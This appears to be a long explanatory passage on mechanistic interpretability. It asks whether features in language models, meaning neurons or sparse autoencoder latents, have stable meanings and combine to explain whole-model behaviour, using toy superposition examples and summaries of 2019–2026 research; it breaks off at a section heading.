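# Whether neural network features with stable meanings compose into whole-model behaviour

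## What has to be true for features to explain a whole network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internals of a trained neural network to work out how it turns its input into its output. In much of this work, researchers split the network's internal state into features, each of which stands for one thing, such as French text or the topic of dogs. They then try to explain the network's behaviour in terms of those features, much as a programmer explains a program in terms of its variables and instructions. Finding the features does not guarantee that the explanation will work, because it also depends on several other assumptions, each of which could be false.

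### Activations, the residual stream and features

A language model is a network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. If the text is "Cats chase dogs" and each word is one token, the model starts with three lists of numbers, one for each token, called embeddings. These pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96), and each layer produces a new list, called an activation, for every token. The token "dogs" therefore has one activation at layer 10 and another at layer 11.

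In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these lists are closely related. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running list at each token, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information between tokens, so the stream at "dogs" can hold information about "cats". MLP layers, which are blocks of simple units called neurons, work on one token at a time. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

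A model with no layers has only the embedding and the final matrix. It predicts from the current token alone, so it can learn little beyond pairs such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Each added layer opens more routes from input to output, and in a simple enough model the final scores are a sum over the routes. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example from a one-layer model completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The model correctly predicts the last letter, "E". Three routes contribute to that score, one directly from the current token, one through attention and one through the MLP. On its own, the direct route favours "Mrs", attention favours "ely" and the MLP favours "ATION". "E" gets the highest total because it is the only continuation that all three routes score fairly highly.

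Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a small example with two dimensions. If "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], then an activation that encodes both is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. The general form, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write it, is

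activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the input at hand. On any one input nearly all the strengths are zero.

The formula does not define what counts as a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah rejects the loosest definition, that any function of the input is a feature, because "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as whatever independent units a representation splits into, and admits that this is fuzzy. To help explain a whole network, a feature must be a property that the network itself represents and uses. A tool that searches for features may also find things the network does not use, so researchers call the tool's units latents, a more cautious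 name. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few latents from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used one and stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### The input side and the output side

A feature has an input side (what makes it active) and an output side (what it changes). A "dogs" feature might be active on "dogs", "puppy" and "Hund". When active, it might raise the score of "bark", or it might make the token easier for later attention layers to pick out. The two sides need not match. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats each latent as a pair of vectors. One is used to determine from the residual stream whether the latent is active, and the other is what the latent adds to the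 stream when it is. A human can understand either vector without understanding the other.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, Liu and Deng found that the share of latents whose output side picks out a coherent group of words rises from close to zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share whose input side does so starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the layers.

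The input side is easier to study. Researchers collect texts on which the latent is active and look for what they have in common, which gives a correlation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that people discover latents by observation but then use them by intervention, and a stronger observed link need not mean a larger effect when somebody edits the latent.

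Even when a feature is proven to affect the output, its effect may differ from one text to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a feature for Paris with a feature that supports copying. One might expect the Paris feature to have much the same effect whether the text is about capitals or tourism. The copying feature always has the same function, but it has to favour a different word whenever the word to copy changes. Researchers therefore need to measure separately what a feature detects, whether it affects the output, and whether that effect is the same across texts.

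### Why researchers want stable parts

The alternative to explaining a network through its parts is to study it input by input, but there are far too many inputs. The tiny one-layer model that completes ACETYLCHOLINE has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which already allows about 69 billion possible three-token inputs. Realistic inputs are fewer, and Olah once hoped this would make the approach workable, but he concluded that they still vary in far too many ways. In a photograph, for example, almost any object could enter the frame from any side.

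Programs also have too many possible inputs to check one by one, but programmers can understand them by reading the code, a finite description that covers every input. Olah compares a network's parameters (its learned weights) to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory, and its features to the program's variables. A reader can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent. Similarly, nobody can interpret a weight connecting two places in a network without knowing what each place represents. Olah therefore treats finding understandable variables as arguably the central task. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into variables would be much harder.

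An example that the economist Herbert Simon used in the 1960s shows how much independent parts can reduce the work of a search. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Blind search needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, about five hundred are enough, because the thief can set each dial separately.

Few real systems separate that cleanly into parts, and Simon called those that nearly do "nearly decomposable". Interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts, so one can study a part on its own and roughly predict its behaviour for a while. Simon's example was a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions within them. Temperatures even out quickly inside each room and only slowly across the building, so after a few hours one thermometer per room is enough.

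A transformer's design does not guarantee that the trained network will be nearly decomposable, meaning made of parts that interact only weakly. Any layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. Networks also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, which makes feature directions overlap so that one feature interferes with the reading of another. A trained network may still be nearly decomposable, but researchers have to measure whether it is. Simon suggested that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our understanding. If he is right, researchers will tend to find the parts of a network that can be separated and may not notice the rest.

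### Frege's two principles

Philosophers of language have argued for over a century about how parts make wholes, and two principles linked to the logician Gottlob Frege apply fairly directly to neural networks. One, the principle of compositionality, is that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "Dogs chase cats" mean different things because the same words are in a different order. The principle is often named after Frege, but Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *From Frege to chatGPT* that he never explicitly formulated it. His former student Rudolf Carnap formulated it and named it after him.

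The other is the context principle, which Frege did state, in 1884: a word has meaning only in the context of a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) explains how both principles can hold, though they seem opposed. A word may get its meaning from all the sentences in which it occurs, while a fixed rule may still determine each sentence's meaning from its words and structure.

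For networks, compositionality is the hope that the meanings of features, and the way they combine, explain the behaviour of the whole model. The context principle is advice to work out what a feature means from its role in the network. A direction in activation space is just a list of numbers, and it gets its meaning from how later layers use it across all the inputs on which it is active. Olah makes the same point about variables in a computer program.

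An explanation built from features has to account for how the parts are arranged. McCoy and colleagues point out that if a network stored "Cats chase dogs" as a plain sum of three word vectors, "Dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. The network must have some way to tie each word to its role, so the parts must represent more than words, or the rule for combining them must do more than add.

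The principle can also be too easy to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that, for any set of expressions a computer could list, any assignment of meanings can be made compositional if one can choose the grammar freely. Similarly, the claim that a network's features compose means very little until someone has specified what the parts are and which rules are allowed.

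### Five claims inside one hope

The hope that features explain a whole network contains five claims:

1. The parts exist, and researchers can find them.
2. Each part has a stable meaning: it responds to the same thing and has the same kind of effect, whatever else is in the input.
3. The effects of several parts combine by a simple rule, ideally addition.
4. The parts recombine, so that they still work in combinations the network did not meet in training.
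5. Together the parts suffice for the whole behaviour.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails, and we can see this in networks small enough to write by hand. Let c be 1 when a text contains "cats" and 0 otherwise, define d the same way for "dogs", and let the output y be the score of "pets" as the next word.

A network could have two units that hold c + d and c − d, where c is 1 if a sentence mentions cats, d is 1 if it mentions dogs, and each is 0 otherwise. "Cats chase dogs" gives 2 and 0, "Cats sleep" gives 1 and 1, and "Dogs sleep" gives 1 and −1. Neither unit stands for one word, but half the sum of the units is c and half the difference is d, so both words exist as directions. Without the unit that holds c − d, a value of 1 in the remaining unit could come from either animal, and no method could recover which.

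Parts that are easy to find can still lack a stable meaning. Suppose the network also has a unit n that is 1 when the text contains "never" and 0 otherwise, and the score is y = d × (1 − 2n). The "dogs" unit d is always active for "dogs", so its meaning would seem stable to someone who studied only what activates it. But it raises the score by 1 in texts without "never" and lowers it by 1 in texts with "never".

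A feature can have a stable meaning even if its effects don't simply add to those of other features. Stable meaning requires only the same kind of effect in every context. If it required exactly the same change in y, addition would follow, since "dogs" would contribute the same amount with or without "cats". For example, suppose y = c + d + h, where h is a third unit that is active only when both animals appear. Then "dogs" always raises y, by 1 on its own and by 2 beside "cats". The separate effects add up to 2, but the joint effect is 3, so the sum needs a correction of 1. One such correction is manageable, but a thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and triples may need corrections too. In practice, features can explain the whole network only if nearly all of these corrections are close to zero, which is the near-decomposability condition again.

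Let one unit be 1 when the first word is "cats", let another be 1 when the last word is "dogs", and let y be their sum. Suppose that in the training texts "cats" only ever appears first and "dogs" only ever appears last. On those texts the units look just like features for the two words, with constant effects that add. But "Dogs chase cats" gives 0, where features for the two words would give 2. McCoy and colleagues describe similar mistakes in trained networks, citing experiments by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object.

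Researchers use the word "compositional" in two senses, one for representations and one for behaviour. A representation is compositional when the network builds the activation for a whole out of pieces for its parts. Behaviour is compositional when the network handles new combinations of familiar parts, which is also called systematicity. People often expect compositional representations to produce compositional behaviour. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on cows and beaches only separately and should be able to represent a cow on a beach.

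Features with stable meanings may not compose as expected. McCoy and colleagues describe a thought experiment with word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". If "queen" were removed from the training text, nothing would put its vector in a sensible place, however orderly the other vectors were.

Good behaviour is also weak evidence that a system is compositional. Russin and colleagues discuss a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. A speaker who combines names with predicates and a speaker who has memorised each sentence separately will agree on all of them. To tell the speakers apart, one has to examine their internal workings, or teach both a new name in one sentence and test whether they understand it with the other predicates.

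Even features that recombine perfectly may leave something out. Suppose y = c + d + r, where r is −3 on texts containing some rare string that nobody tested and 0 on all others. Everything a researcher has established about "cats" and "dogs" holds in both old and new combinations, but the prediction c + d is badly wrong whenever the string appears. Bricken and colleagues therefore want a good set of features to explain a significant portion of what the layer does, and they also ask when each feature is active and what it changes downstream.

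An explanation can also match a network's output without following the network's own computation. If we test the plain network y = c + d only on texts that mention both animals or neither, the formula y = 2c predicts every score correctly, even though it gives "dogs" no role. Switching off the "dogs" unit on "Cats chase dogs" lowers the network's score from 2 to 1, but the formula predicts no change.

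## Deciding whether single neurons can serve as the parts

The network's own neurons are the obvious parts to try first. Every transformer already has them, so there is no need to train a second model and then check whether its units match anything in the original. A neuron in an MLP layer reads the residual stream at one token and computes a single number, its activation. The layer multiplies that number by the neuron's own vector and adds the result back to the stream. The vector is the same on every input, which is one of the two things a part with a stable meaning needs.

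Neurons also have an advantage over the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that you could multiply a model's embeddings by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but every coordinate would hold something different, so there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything. This doesn't work for neurons because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which may encourage features to line up with neurons. It doesn't guarantee that they will, and for years most of the evidence suggested that they didn't.

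### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The standard objection to using neurons as the parts is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active reveals very little about the input.

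According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of what activates the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 of the neurons, or 1.7%, got an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activation.

Polysemantic neurons can have a fairly harmless cause. In the earlier example, the units for c + d and c − d both respond to cats and to dogs, but together they still distinguish the two animals perfectly. Polysemanticity can also come from superposition, which is a more serious problem because no choice of directions can keep all the features apart when there are more features than dimensions.

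### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a very small network to find out when superposition happens. It takes a list x of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the original:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads the features back out by measuring how far h points along each direction. The list b holds a constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

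Suppose there are three features and h has only two dimensions. The fairest arrangement is three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each arrow overlaps with itself by 1 and with each of the others by −0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. With b = 0, the reading of the first feature is therefore

output₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

and the other two readings follow the same pattern. The terms with −0.5 are the interference.

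| Active features | Input | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Two | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly, because the interference it causes is negative and ReLU removes it. When two features are active, each halves the reading of the other. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and h is exactly (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

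Whether this code is worth using depends on how often features are active together. The alternative is to store two features at right angles and drop the third, which gives a squared error of 1 whenever the dropped feature is active. The three-arrow code has a squared error of 0 when one feature is active, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, the average error is 0.01 for dropping one feature and about 0.00015 for the three-arrow code, which is about 66 times less. If each is active half the time, the averages are 0.5 and 0.56. The two methods break even at about 46%. Most things a language model might represent, such as a particular person or programming error, are absent from nearly all text, so superposition looks like the better choice by this calculation.

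ReLU is essential to the bargain. Without it, even a single active feature would leave readings of −0.5 on the other two.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they let training determine the arrangement. They trained a network with five dimensions on artificial data with 20 features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, the network stored only the five most important ones, at right angles to each other. As they made the features rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without ReLU stored only the top five no matter how rare the features were.

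These results led Elhage and colleagues to suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger ones, in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, the parts worth studying are the neurons of the imaginary larger network, which researchers have to extract with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. But the experimenters chose the toy model's features, whereas a language model's features are not known in advance. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings would hold in real networks.

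### The claim that neurons were clean all along

Superposition nevertheless became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, and much of the field moved to dictionaries of learned latents. The dispute reopened in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence.

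In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread out into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons and later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

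The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed to support the same view, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture and weak tools. After later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. On the superposition account, one would expect a small network to combine unrelated things in the same neuron. The smaller versions instead had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger versions had several neurons for more specific kinds.

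Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. The audits count "poles" rather than neurons. In many current models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be negative as well as positive, and each sign counts as one pole. Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14 in 2023, the median neuron scored 0. However, a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles in the Qwen audits. The opposite pairs in the toy model share a dimension in the same way.

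Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mess to the way neurons grow during training, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This history makes the mixture seem reasonable, but it is less clear that it makes the neuron one part with one meaning. The neuron passes only a number to later layers, so distinguishing which of the three texts produced it requires input from other neurons.

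### Measuring neurons by what they do

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more of the measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few blocks of neurons ("experts").

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. On every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and ablated the rest (set them to zero). The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its extreme values, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range. An analysis can largely ignore weak activations, where neurons tend to look most confusing.

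Next they traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". A neuron that responds to very different texts can still have a single mode if it plays the same role in all of them. Most neurons had either one mode or one with a much larger effect than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

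Then AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since a description as vague as "places in the American West" would probably separate Colorado passages from random ones. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token and replace the real values with the predictions. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The descriptions also let a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

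Tigges and colleagues make a more modest claim than the title of Cammarata's essay. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions that a short description can cover. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder latents, and had used them to trace circuits from input to output.

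### The "John" neuron

Most of the older evidence against neurons concerned which inputs activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what neurons add to the residual stream.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix hacking with the New Testament, but in both cases it adds the token "John" to the residual stream. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention "John".

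Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find out what a neuron's output vector means. The method comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). As Elie describes it in *J-space, open models*, the method slightly changes the residual stream at one layer while the model reads a text, records how the final layer changes in response, and averages that response over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix that converts any vector added at that layer into its typical effect at the end of the network, and then into scores for words. For the "John" neuron, "John" ranks near the top.

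With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found, partly by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

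The 1% is a share of cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the 90% of poles in Cammarata's audit. The lens is also limited as evidence of stable meaning. It averages over prompts to give each output vector one reading per layer, so it would hide an effect that changed from text to text. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and watched the output, and that kind of test could catch such a change.

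### Why the neurons and the residual stream may differ

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason why neurons might be cleaner than the toy model suggests. She believes that something like superposition happens in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not in the neurons. Her claim covers well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

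The residual stream has a much greater need for compression than the neurons do. All of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, for example, write into a stream of only 1,600 dimensions. Compressing the neurons as well would add more interference. Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, thinks the noise would be too great and that correcting it would probably use more resources than the compression saved. She also cites a method that splits a network's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Her argument is about what training should produce, and she presents it as her current belief. If she is right, Elhage and colleagues' model describes the stream better than the neurons, and many of the polysemantic neurons need another explanation.

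### What the percentages count

Some researchers remain unconvinced that single neurons can serve as the parts. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treated neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features in a way that depends on context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, explanations built from neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those built from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is the kind of old architecture that produces messy neurons, so this result is probably only weak evidence about current language models.

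inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, went after the sparsity result, which came from a single model. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one it measured how many neurons the model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. The share falls as models grow. In the Gemma 3 family it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models as well, from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

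Even for Goodfire's own model, the share depends on how neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, out of the ablation. When that expert is counted, the model needs about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together. So 7.8%, 12% and 18% are all defensible figures for the same model at the same loss, and each is a small minority of the neurons.

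The same study raises a doubt about how selective neurons in mixture-of-experts models are. The router tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, so its neurons receive text that has already been sorted. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore seems to come from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token and where inneratom-ai has yet to run the check. It doesn't apply to the audit of Qwen3-32B, which has no router. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure but has not published the results.

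Cammarata acknowledges that this figure depends on the activation threshold. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations gives more functions per neuron. In the samples that Cammarata examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. Tools can also make a neuron appear to have more functions than it does. One tool listed unrelated uses for the Titanic neuron because it analysed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

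Whether a neuron does one job depends on how jobs are counted. Closely related idioms in two languages could be one job or two. The "John" neuron has two jobs by its inputs and one by its output, and the "do it yourself" neuron has one job only if its training history counts. Cammarata thinks these choices matter little compared with the reason why things share a neuron. But being too relaxed about them is risky, because a person or an AI agent who may choose the description after seeing the examples can find something in common between almost any two texts. The best protection is to test whether the description predicts activations on new text, so the 73% from Tigges and colleagues is probably stronger evidence than the 90%.

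The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results came from and points out that researchers want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has foreseen. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens known to disrupt models, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. A neuron that means "Colorado" in ordinary web text might do something else in a jailbreak, and an average over ordinary text would hardly show it.

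### Clean neurons might still not compose

Even if the optimists are right on every one of these counts, their evidence would mainly support the claims that the parts exist and that each has a fairly stable meaning. It would be much weaker evidence that the parts combine by a simple rule. In the three-arrow code, for example, an auditor who activated the features one at a time would give all three a perfect score, but the code would still halve the readings when two features were active and lose them entirely when all three were.

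Most of the tests so far examine neurons one at a time. The 73% comes from replacing a single neuron's activations with predictions based on its description. If thousands of neurons were replaced this way at once, the errors might cancel or accumulate. The ablation experiment changes many neurons together, but it shows only that the weak activations are dispensable on average. It doesn't explain how the strong activations, which the model depends on, combine. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 286,000 strong activations on each token, so about 41 billion pairs could interact.

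If Linsefors is right, every neuron reads from a residual stream in which thousands of features overlap, so even a neuron with a clear meaning can pick up interference from unrelated features.

The practical results don't settle the matter either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They also found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does. A neuron can be useful for steering even if no one knows how it interacts with the rest of the network.

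Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors so that each steered a language model towards its own task, while their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Someone who tested each vector alone would have called both legible. Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, so the result proves that such cases exist in ordinary language models but leaves open how common they are. One could object that these vectors are unnatural and that a network's own neurons would behave better. Hewitt replies that anyone who relies on "natural" directions should first define the word in a way that excludes the counterexamples. Whether neurons behave better can be tested more directly by activating several together and comparing their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects.

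## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders and checking that they are the right units

Even if neurons are good units for analysing the MLP layers, they don't help much with the residual stream, where any direction could represent a feature. To find those directions, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs find many latents that people can understand, but it is much less clear that these latents are the units the network uses.

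### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE for one site in a network, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. They run the network on a large amount of text and collect the activation x at that site for each token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns x into a list of latent strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

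Each row of the matrix W_enc measures how well x matches one pattern, and the constants in b_enc set how good the match must be before the latent is active. The list f of latent strengths is usually much longer than x. The second half, the decoder, computes the rebuilt activation x̂ using the sum given earlier, b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with one direction d for each latent.

Training chooses the encoder's weights and the directions d together. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise

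‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without pushing more latents to zero.

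With more directions than dimensions, x can be written as a sum of those directions in infinitely many ways. Sparsity makes the problem solvable by giving the SAE a criterion for choosing among them.

Last, researchers label each latent from the texts that activate it and test the label on new text, as they do for neurons. Because the SAE's training uses no information about what later layers do with x, Bricken and colleagues treated a latent's effect on the output as an independent check on its label.

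Researchers have three main choices to make:

- **Sparsity rule.** The L1 penalty also weakens latents that ought to be strong, so newer SAEs often use other rules. TopK keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token, so some tokens can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets it to zero below that.
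- **Dictionary size.** Nothing in the method says how many latents there should be. Published dictionaries range from hundreds to tens of millions.
- **Site.** Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through the model. It is smaller than an MLP layer, which makes training cheaper, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features.

### What the two Anthropic studies found

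Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent was active on Arabic script. This script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Increasing the latent's activation made the model write Arabic script, and no single neuron was equivalent to the latent.

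*Towards Monosemanticity* trained a second model from a different random start. Its dictionary also had an Arabic latent, and the activity of the two Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91. Across all latents, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Templeton and colleagues then showed that the method works on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When they fixed this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

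Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. They estimate that finding a dedicated latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working latents. About 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead, meaning that none was active in a sample of ten million tokens. Several latents together can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together be enough to identify New York City.

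### A perfect score with the wrong units

An SAE can do as well as possible on both of its training goals and still have the wrong units. Take the earlier code that stores three features in two dimensions, with arrows at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If one or two features are active at a time, always with strength 1, there are six possible activations: the three arrows and the three sums of pairs, such as (0.5, 0.87) for the first two arrows.

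An SAE with six latents, one pointing at each of these activations, can rebuild every activation exactly using only the strongest latent on each input, so no other SAE could score better. But half of its latents represent pairs of features, and the latent for the first feature is inactive whenever another feature is active too.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that sparse coding can recover individual features if they are sparse enough and their directions satisfy a "spark" condition. The spark is the size of the smallest set of directions in which one is a combination of the others. For the three arrows it is 3. The usual guarantee requires fewer active features than half the spark, which here means only one at a time. Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so nobody can check the condition directly. Recovery can also fail whatever the directions are. *From Approximation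 to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only tries to rebuild activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

A larger example shows how the best dictionary can depend on the data. Suppose a network represents nine languages and nine topics, each as a direction at right angles to all the others. One dictionary has 18 latents, such as "French" and "cooking". Another has 81, such as "French cooking", each active whenever both of its properties are present. Either dictionary can rebuild the activations exactly.

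| Text | Active combined latents | Active separate latents | L1 penalty, combined | L1 penalty, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language, one topic | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Three languages, three topics | 9 | 6 | 4.2 | 6 |

Sparsity favours the combined latents if every text has one language and one topic. If every text mixes three of each, a rule that counts active latents favours separate language and topic latents, because six of these replace nine combined ones. The L1 penalty adds up strengths instead, and it still favours the combined latents because each of the nine needs only a third of the strength.

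Researchers can't tell from any of these numbers which units the network uses. Its later layers might respond to "French" and "cooking" separately, or only to the two combined. The activations could be the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at what the rest of the network does with them.

### Latents that split as the dictionary grows

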